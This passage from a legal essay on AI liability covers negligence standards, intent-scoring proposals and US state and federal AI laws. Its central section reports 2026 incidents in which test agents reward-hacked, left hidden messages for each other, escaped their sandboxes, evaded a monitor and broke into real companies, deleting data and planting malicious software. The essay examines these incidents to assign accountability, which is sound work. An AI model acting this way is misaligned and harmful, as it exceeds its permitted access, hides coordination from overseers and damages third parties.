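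Because the effect so often fails to appear, no one can be practically certain that a particular model will become misaligned, so the company's fault falls short of knowledge. But an unreliable effect can still be foreseeable, and a company can test whether its own model is affected. The company is at least reckless if it opens the helpline after those tests turn up harmful answers.

Since Dubiński and colleagues published their results in April 2026, reasonable testing by a developer with suspect data should arguably include prompts that resemble that data. Publication also makes deliberate abuse easier. A contractor who slips insecure code into a rival's training data, hoping to corrupt the model, acts with purpose, although the same code could have got there by accident.

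### Proving fault inside an opaque model

A claimant can prove that a developer was careless without understanding the model's parameters, because the developer's staff made decisions about data, tests and release, and most of those decisions leave records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually detailed idea of what such records contain. In February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. By spring, it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings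 from its automatic monitors, which left flawed tasks in use.

In a lawsuit, the discarded training and the freeze would help Anthropic show that it took care. The dismissed warnings would help the claimant, because a warning that named the faulty task gave the company notice of the problem. Anthropic said in August that it was tightening its rules for dismissing warnings. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use such later improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. But the courts can admit the earlier warnings and a company's public statements about them.

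Internal risk assessments can be even more useful, because they may record that managers understood a danger and why they accepted it. Like a carmaker's cost-benefit calculations, they can help either side, depending on what the company did next. Logs are most useful for reconstructing a particular event, so a court should be suspicious of a company that deletes them once it expects a claim.

Records can also be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, but missed a set that contained another incident. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat seemed well behaved in ordinary safety tests because it misbehaved only where it could see a grader. A clean test record is therefore limited evidence that a model is safe, but much better evidence that the developer was careful, if the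 tests were reasonable at the time.

The larger difficulty is that the developer holds all of this material. Claimants in American civil suits can demand relevant documents, but they need money, experts and some idea of what to ask for. Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect. If a system caused a foreseeable type of harm, the court would assume the system was defective unless the company proved that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The European Union's new product liability directive contains a milder version for cases too technically complex for the claimant to prove. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

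Hilbert's proposal is attractive because the developer can run comparison experiments and the claimant usually can't. It would be harsh on a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's model and has no access to the original training data. A court could reasonably expect such a company to explain only its own changes.

### Reading intent from the system's behaviour

Two recent proposals would have courts or regulators look for evidence of fault in how an AI system behaves. *Operational Agency* recommends that courts treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The system wouldn't become a legal person. The court would enter its findings in a graph of who and what contributed to the harm, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer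 and the user.

In one of the proposal's examples, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for any copying, the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Examining the system might reveal that it was built to collect as much data as possible and had no check for copyright, which would suggest that the developer was responsible.

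Safeguards are the most useful of the three features because people choose them directly, but courts already examine them in ordinary negligence cases. Pursuit of goals is a much less reliable guide to what the company intended. The model that learned to cheat pursued high scores relentlessly, yet a developer trying to prevent cheating could produce a similar model by accident. A court that inferred intent from the system's goals would then mistake carelessness for deliberate wrongdoing. Prediction has a similar problem, since a model may predict a consequence that no one at the company thought of.

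In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a score instead. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an AI system that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight might score 3.0, just enough for the second-highest level. At that level, a lawyer should have to approve the important clauses. Developers could lower the score by limiting the system's memory, planning or use of tools.

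Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has validated the test, that the thresholds are provisional, and that developers might build systems to perform differently under evaluation. Small disagreements between assessors could also change the result. If one assessor gave the contract system one point less for foresight, its average would fall to 2.8 and it would drop a level.

A more basic objection is that the test measures how purposefully a system acts, not whether its purposes are harmful or where they came from. A driverless car that plans its route well and never hurts anyone could score highly. The model that praised Nazis after training on insecure code might score close to zero, because it only answered questions without making plans. The score is more useful as evidence of what precautions a system needed. If a company knew that its contract system could act independently for long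 periods, and removed the lawyer's approval to save time, a claimant could use the score to argue that the company was careless.

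## AI agents that broke into outside companies during tests

The model that Anthropic trained to cheat attacked other companies only in simulations. In 2026, models that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave broke into real companies' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the models' hacking ability.

Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. The model works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools and takes many steps without a person directing each one. It typically has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The target should be a dummy inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers from which the model can't reach anyone else.

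### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately not turned on its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous activity in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The models ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service.

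According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had begun two months earlier, during training:

- On 12 May an agent left a note in the software service for other agents, although OpenAI meant them to work alone.
- On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the service. An OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access late that month.
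- On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. The security team rebuilt it and revoked credentials that agents had obtained, and testing resumed.
- By 8 July agents were online again and leaving each other messages.
- On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier.

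OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right flag. They kept attacking because they had read that the published version of the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

### Anthropic's four incidents

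OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reported three intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open.

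- In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task and finding that it couldn't.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
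- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic first said that these break-ins were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it partly withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and it calls their behaviour reckless. Whether Anthropic itself was reckless in the legal sense depends instead on what its staff knew.

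### What each company chose and what it failed to do

The setup was much the same in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so the table treats them together.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal it chose | Solve hacking tasks, some possibly unsolvable | Break into a fictional target and find the flag |
| Safeguards it switched off | Classifiers, and the system prompt and other controls used in its products | Classifiers and its usual monitoring for misuse |
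| What it told the models | To pursue advanced attacks | That they were in a simulation with no internet access |
| Failure to isolate | Connected the sandbox to a service that could reach the internet | Didn't check that the internet connection was closed |
| Failure to monitor | Ran its monitors on other work but not on these tests | Mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards |
| Warnings it missed | Notes and internet access in May, and the crash in July | None that its staff are known to have seen |

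Both companies induced their models to hack. If a model had declined to attack the dummy target, the company would have learned little about its abilities. But both companies wanted their models to stay inside the test and not attack outsiders.

Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to inducing the break-ins, because it ordered an attack and told the model that nothing around it was real. It acted like a film director who tells an actor to fire a gun that the director wrongly believes is loaded with blanks. The director intends the shot but not the wound. OpenAI's models had to break out of their sandbox first, so they departed further from what the company had asked for.

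The law treats a person's chosen means as intended. That principle covers OpenAI's decision to switch off its classifier safeguards to measure its models, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, which the agents chose as a way to pass the test. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the research model had increasingly rewarded complicated cheating. The case for inducement would be much stronger if managers had noticed this and kept the training because scores were rising, but OpenAI says it discovered the pattern only when it investigated.

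Negligence fits OpenAI's conduct much better. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and it says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate somewhat overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI later improved it using what it learned from the incident. Still, extending a monitor to a dangerous test is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. OpenAI also found that its usual product setup could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It had a fair reason not to use that setup, since it wanted to measure the models without it, but leaving it out made isolation and monitoring more important.

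OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. This might have been enough in May, but by 8 July the company had just revoked credentials that agents had obtained through the same service, and it restarted the tests without live monitoring.

Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on who knew what. The company says the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the agents' messages or realise their significance. But a team had seen the messages in May, and employees' knowledge normally counts as the company's in a negligence claim. Recklessness would be easier to prove if internal documents showed that someone understood the danger and approved the restart anyway.

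Anthropic had less warning, but its failure was simpler to prevent, because it only had to check that the connection was closed, not know about undiscovered flaws. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough time for a live monitor to intervene. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. American law doesn't usually make a company pay for an independent contractor's carelessness, although there are exceptions for dangerous work. Anthropic would still be responsible for its own failure to check and monitor.

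When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead far less often, so clear limits in the prompt might have protected the company it attacked. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. In the replays, it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Its reasoning also led one of Anthropic's newer monitors to mistake the attack for a simulation. A closed connection would have prevented the harm in both cases.

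### Hilbert's chain of intent

Hilbert uses one of these incidents as an example. He does not name the companies in his text, but he cites OpenAI's announcement and Hugging Face's technical timeline, so he means the Hugging Face break-in. He describes it as about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. He argues that every AI output comes from human intentions in five layers, numbered 0 to 4. OpenAI was responsible for all five layers in this case, which makes the incident a simple test of his account.

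- Layer 0 is the objective. OpenAI rewarded completed tasks.
- Layer 1 is training and alignment. Some of OpenAI's training reinforced cheating.
- Layer 2 is deployment, including prompts and safeguards. OpenAI ran the models without classifiers.
- Layer 3 is the user's request. OpenAI's own staff set the hacking tasks.
- Layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. OpenAI missed the warnings from May.

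Hilbert grades fault by how specifically someone intended the result. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land and so acts with purpose. If the die is fair, any fault for a harmful roll is recklessness or negligence, depending on what was foreseeable. Hilbert imagines harm occurring only when the same number comes up five times in a row, and suggests that a clear warning could shift responsibility to whoever rolls the die.

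He puts the chance of this at 0.01%, which is right for rolling one particular number five times in a row. The chance of five matching rolls of any number is about 0.08%, so if a million people each rolled five times, about 770 would get such a run. Similarly, Anthropic says that developers run hacking tests many thousands of times, so even very rare behaviour is likely to turn up.

Hilbert then asks three questions at each layer. The first is attribution, or which description of the conduct was intentional. OpenAI intended to test hacking without its usual safeguards, but not to break into Hugging Face. The second is causation, which covers whether a choice led to the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The missing monitors matter most to this second question. The third is apportionment, or how much of the responsibility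 each party should bear. This is easy to decide for OpenAI but harder for Anthropic and Irregular. If a court can't separate their contributions, Hilbert would let it hold each liable for the whole loss.

### The responsibility gap

By contrast, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. A machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour, so its maker may lose both the control and the knowledge, in which case Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for what it does.

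In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, its commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war and no one could fairly be held responsible for these.

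Sparrow and Hilbert both compare developers to parents but draw opposite conclusions. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. Hilbert compares developers to a parent who lends the car to a 15-year-old for driving lessons. Hilbert's comparison fits the break-ins during tests better, because the models were still in their developers' care and the developers could have stopped the tests at any time. Sparrow's comparison fits an open model that a stranger has downloaded and retrained.

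Matthias also requires more foresight than the law does. Under the law, it is enough that OpenAI should have expected the general kind of harm, even if nobody there foresaw that agents would turn a software service into a message board. The sandbox is good evidence that OpenAI did expect that kind of harm, since there is little reason to isolate a hacking test unless the model might attack something outside it. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

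Ordinary negligence therefore closes the accountability gap in most cases like these, and Hilbert's appeal to intent adds little. Someone chose an objective for every AI system, so the existence of that choice can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The programmers of the shopping program that ordered radioactive material had lawful intentions at every layer, and they were still not at fault. They differ from OpenAI in whether the harm was foreseeable and how much care they took.

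Hilbert sometimes applies "intent" too broadly. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe on the rule that people intend the means they choose, but here the AI agents chose the means. His fifth layer can also include simple failures to notice a problem, which are nearly the opposite of intentional acts.

Hilbert says the chain of intent would break only if a system replaced all its inherited goals with goals of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access that might help the group. One hesitated over attacking a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Hilbert could still trace all of this to the original reward for solving tasks. But a court can learn very little about who was at fault from a test that even these agents don't come close to meeting.

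Hilbert doesn't say that OpenAI intended the attack, and his scale runs from purpose down to negligence. A court would lose the distinction between negligence and inducement only if it ignored that scale and treated an intended design as an intended harm. That mistake could also hurt victims, who might lose the benefit of the defendant's insurance.

Part of the gap remains when nobody could have foreseen the harm even with proper care. No one is at fault in that case, although the law could still make a company pay. Another part remains when individuals deserve too little blame for the harm done. The OpenAI team that saw the notes in May may not have understood them, and the leaders who handled the crash in July may never have heard about the notes. The company can be negligent even if none of its employees did anything very bad.

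### What has followed legally

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. Their letter alleged that the company was "on notice of the risks" and never confirmed that its sandbox was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports that an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They told OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running such tests until it could run them safely. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

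The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) reports that in October the Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI. The Commission doesn't need to prove intent. It can call a practice unfair if the practice is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. This test resembles the one in *Carroll Towing*. Because the immediate victims of the break-ins were companies rather than consumers, the Commission may find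 it easier to act against misleading promises about safety.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public rights. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

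The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing its technology without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is an accusation of recklessness, because a company can know that a safeguard is missing without knowing that a break-in is practically certain. It could still matter for the nuisance claim, since in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard.

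OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic's incidents partly support that complaint. But widespread carelessness is no defence, and OpenAI had warnings that Anthropic apparently didn't.

No lawsuit by Hugging Face, or by any organisation whose systems Claude entered, has come to light. Such a suit would face obstacles whether it alleged intentional access or negligence. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over intentional unauthorised access but not over negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, and most of the loss from investigating and repairing a hacked system is financial.

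### What the next developer must foresee

Developers that run hacking tests can no longer say, as they could in early 2026, that an escape into a real company is only a theoretical danger. They must expect a capable model to look for a way out of the sandbox when it is stuck, and must allow for flaws in the sandbox that nobody has found yet. They therefore need a way to detect escapes as well as prevent them.

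In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while standards of care are still forming. The precautions that Anthropic now asks of its testing partners give courts something to measure against:

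- Check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision.
- Make sure that each task can be solved.
- Phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the test.
- Monitor the model continuously, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Bills in Congress would add further duties. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a driverless car runs a red light. There are similar grounds for inferring fault when an agent enters an outside company's systems during a test.

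Better-behaved models still need these precautions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious, so passing similar checks is a weak reason to relax the other precautions. Some tests can't be sealed off from the internet, and close supervision matters most in these. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

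The warning also applies to products. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. He hadn't asked for that, and the company behind the agent presumably didn't anticipate this particular case. But after the summer of 2026, a company that sells agents can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen that one would break into a system to finish a task.

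## State and federal laws on intent and reasonable care

Judges decide most disputes over AI harm under general rules of negligence, but several American states have also passed laws specifically for AI. These laws differ on whether a company must have intended the harm. Texas usually requires intent. Colorado's legislature instead adopted a duty of reasonable care in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect.

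### Intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, nobody may build or release an AI system:

- in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, which can be a group defined by age
- with the "sole intent" of infringing someone's constitutional rights
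- with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes.

Few of the best-known cases would meet these tests. Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images, but xAI built its image tools to make other pictures too, so sexualised images were hardly its sole intent. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm, so the first ban probably wouldn't cover what the chatbot allegedly told Adam Raine. Texas's own suit against OpenAI, over age checks and safety promises, doesn't depend on OpenAI intending to harm anyone.

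Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days' notice, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

A company also escapes liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but the defence doesn't expressly require them to fix what they find. Oddly, the Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, even though carelessness alone doesn't breach any of the four bans and care doesn't excuse intentional discrimination.

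### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

By contrast, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The act defined such discrimination by its result, as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race or other listed characteristics, and did not require intent.

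Most deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year. A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A company that met all these requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that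 xAI's challenge could delay it.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act has no duty of care and no annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* points out. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), deployers must tell people when an automated tool will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the tool played. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review of the decision, to the extent this is "commercially reasonable".

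Developers must still tell deployers about a tool's limitations, but the 2024 act covered those that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", while the new one covers only those that are known. A developer that never tests its tool on older applicants therefore has less to disclose, which restores some of the incentive not to test.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

In a hypothetical case, a software company trains a hiring tool on ten years of a retailer's decisions. The retailer mostly hired people in their twenties, so the tool learns to mark down long careers and early graduation dates. It recommends 30% of applicants under 40 for interview, but 12% of equally qualified applicants over 40. Nobody at either company wanted this result or checked for it.

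| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act, had it taken effect | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attorney general must prove | Intent to discriminate | A failure to take reasonable care against a known or foreseeable risk | Missing notices, explanations, reviews or records |
| Use of the 30% and 12% figures | Not enough alone to prove intent | Good evidence of unequal impact, but not of carelessness | Irrelevant to these duties |
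| Software company | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable only if it failed to supply or keep the required information |
| Retailer | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable only if it failed to inform applicants, offer a review or keep records |

Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have shown fairly easily that the risk was foreseeable. Biased hiring data is a familiar problem, and in 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. Comparing recommendation rates by age is also an inexpensive precaution. The companies' best defence would have been that the impact wasn't "unlawful", because the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Marking people down for an early graduation year is too close to marking them down for their age for that defence to work well.

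If the retailer sees the figures and keeps the tool because it saves time, it is now acting knowingly, but it still might not be liable in Texas. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men. The US Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination under the Constitution means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts read the Act the same way, the retailer can keep rejecting older people as long as that isn't its aim.

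The Texas attorney general might also have trouble investigating. He can demand information under the Act only after receiving a complaint through a website for consumers, and the Act's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". This arguably excludes a rejected job applicant.

None of the three statutes gives applicants a new right to sue, so they would have to rely on earlier discrimination laws, such as the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that workers can bring claims under the Act over a practice that harms older workers more than younger ones, even if nobody intended that. Some appeals courts don't extend this to job applicants. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, so applicants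 mostly have to sue for themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants over 40 could proceed as a group against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers.

Suing as a group helps because one applicant's case is hard to prove from the figures. The hypothetical tool rejects 880 of every 1,000 older applicants, and it would have rejected 700 at the younger applicants' rate. So the bias explains only 180 of the 880 rejections, or about one in five. An individual could find stronger evidence by getting the tool and rerunning the same application with a later graduation date.

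Colorado's new law helps with one part of such a claim by confirming that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it directs courts to divide the fault between them. If a court awarded $100,000 and put 60% of the fault on the software company, that company would owe $60,000. The retailer couldn't use a contract to make the software company cover the retailer's share. But the applicant might lose the $60,000 if the software company went bankrupt, because the law adds no requirement that one defendant pay the other's share.

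### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, limits defences rather than imposing duties. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

Legislators were mainly guarding against a future problem. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, which told the tribunal in the bereavement refund case that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

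The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In response, the legislature amended the bill so that defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability. They can also argue comparative fault, meaning that someone else, such as a user or another company, was partly or wholly to blame, and raise any other affirmative defence the law already allows.

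Under AB 316, a developer whose agent breaks into another company may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The banned argument is hard to distinguish from this foreseeability defence, because a lawyer can present much the same facts either way. The law's main effect is probably on causation. A defendant can sometimes escape liability when an independent person's unexpected act comes between its carelessness and the harm, and AB 316 makes it much harder to present the AI as that person.

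*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail." The law is simple, but its power is limited because a claimant must still prove every element of negligence. The pharmacy chain that tested children's doses thoroughly and found nothing wrong would still win a negligence case in California.

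### Model conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

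An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly lists three routes to such a catastrophe. The model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it might evade its developer's or user's control. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same words.

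The first version of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), explicitly refers to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". The reference describes a danger that the developer must plan for. It doesn't make the developer guilty of those crimes, and the model can't be convicted of them. The wording is still puzzling when applied to a model, because murder and theft require a guilty mind, and the law doesn't recognise one in a machine.

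A sensible reading is to ask what a person who did the same things with the same information would have intended. But Anthropic had told Claude that its targets were simulated, and a person who honestly believed that would probably lack the intent for theft. The laws avoid this difficulty for hacking by listing cyberattacks separately, without requiring anyone to show that a crime took place.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and to follow it, but they largely decide what it contains. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* slightly overstates this by summarising the law as requiring developers to manage, assess and mitigate those risks. Large developers must also publish a report on each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report serious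 safety incidents. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours.

New York's original RAISE Act banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is close to an ordinary duty of care. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban, cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and mentions "due care" only in its opening statement of purpose. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

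The amendments also narrowed what developers must report. The original list included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if that was evidence of increased risk. This would plausibly have covered the break-ins at outside companies during tests. In the final version, most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Without such harm, a developer must report only if a model deceives it to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

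Victims can't sue under the RAISE Act, but it could still help them in a negligence case, because if a developer ignores its own published framework, the claimant can use that framework as a standard against it. New York law is more favourable to developers than California law in one respect, because the RAISE Act leaves them free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, and a "factor" might include the AI's own behaviour.

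### Liability bills in Congress

No federal statute sets general rules on who pays for harm done by AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed one in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue over a defective and unreasonably dangerous product without proving carelessness. Deployers would be liable in some cases, such as when they substantially changed the system. The bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could still give people stronger protection. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

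Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had proposed nearly the reverse in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have made developers who published certain technical documents immune from civil suits over errors that occurred when professionals such as doctors or lawyers used their products. The immunity would have covered ordinary negligence but not recklessness or wilful misconduct.

The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could no longer defend itself against such a claim by saying it didn't intend the model's action. The draft wouldn't override stronger state laws, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

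Other federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but it can pressure the state through lawsuits and federal funding. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas bill in June 2025, he wrote that if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement, his agencies should make sure Texas didn't lose federal money.

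### Whether the law should require intent

Supporters of an intent requirement say it gives developers certainty. A company knows its own aims but can't know every effect its model will have on every group. Colorado's 2024 act named twelve characteristics, from age to veteran status. Suppose a developer tests a perfectly fair tool once for each characteristic, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Managers who see that number may well worry about being sued for discrimination even when their tool is fair.

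Critics of broader duties also argue that they drive away innovation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears in the technology industry that the 2024 act would make companies avoid Colorado. Trump's order also said that the act might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

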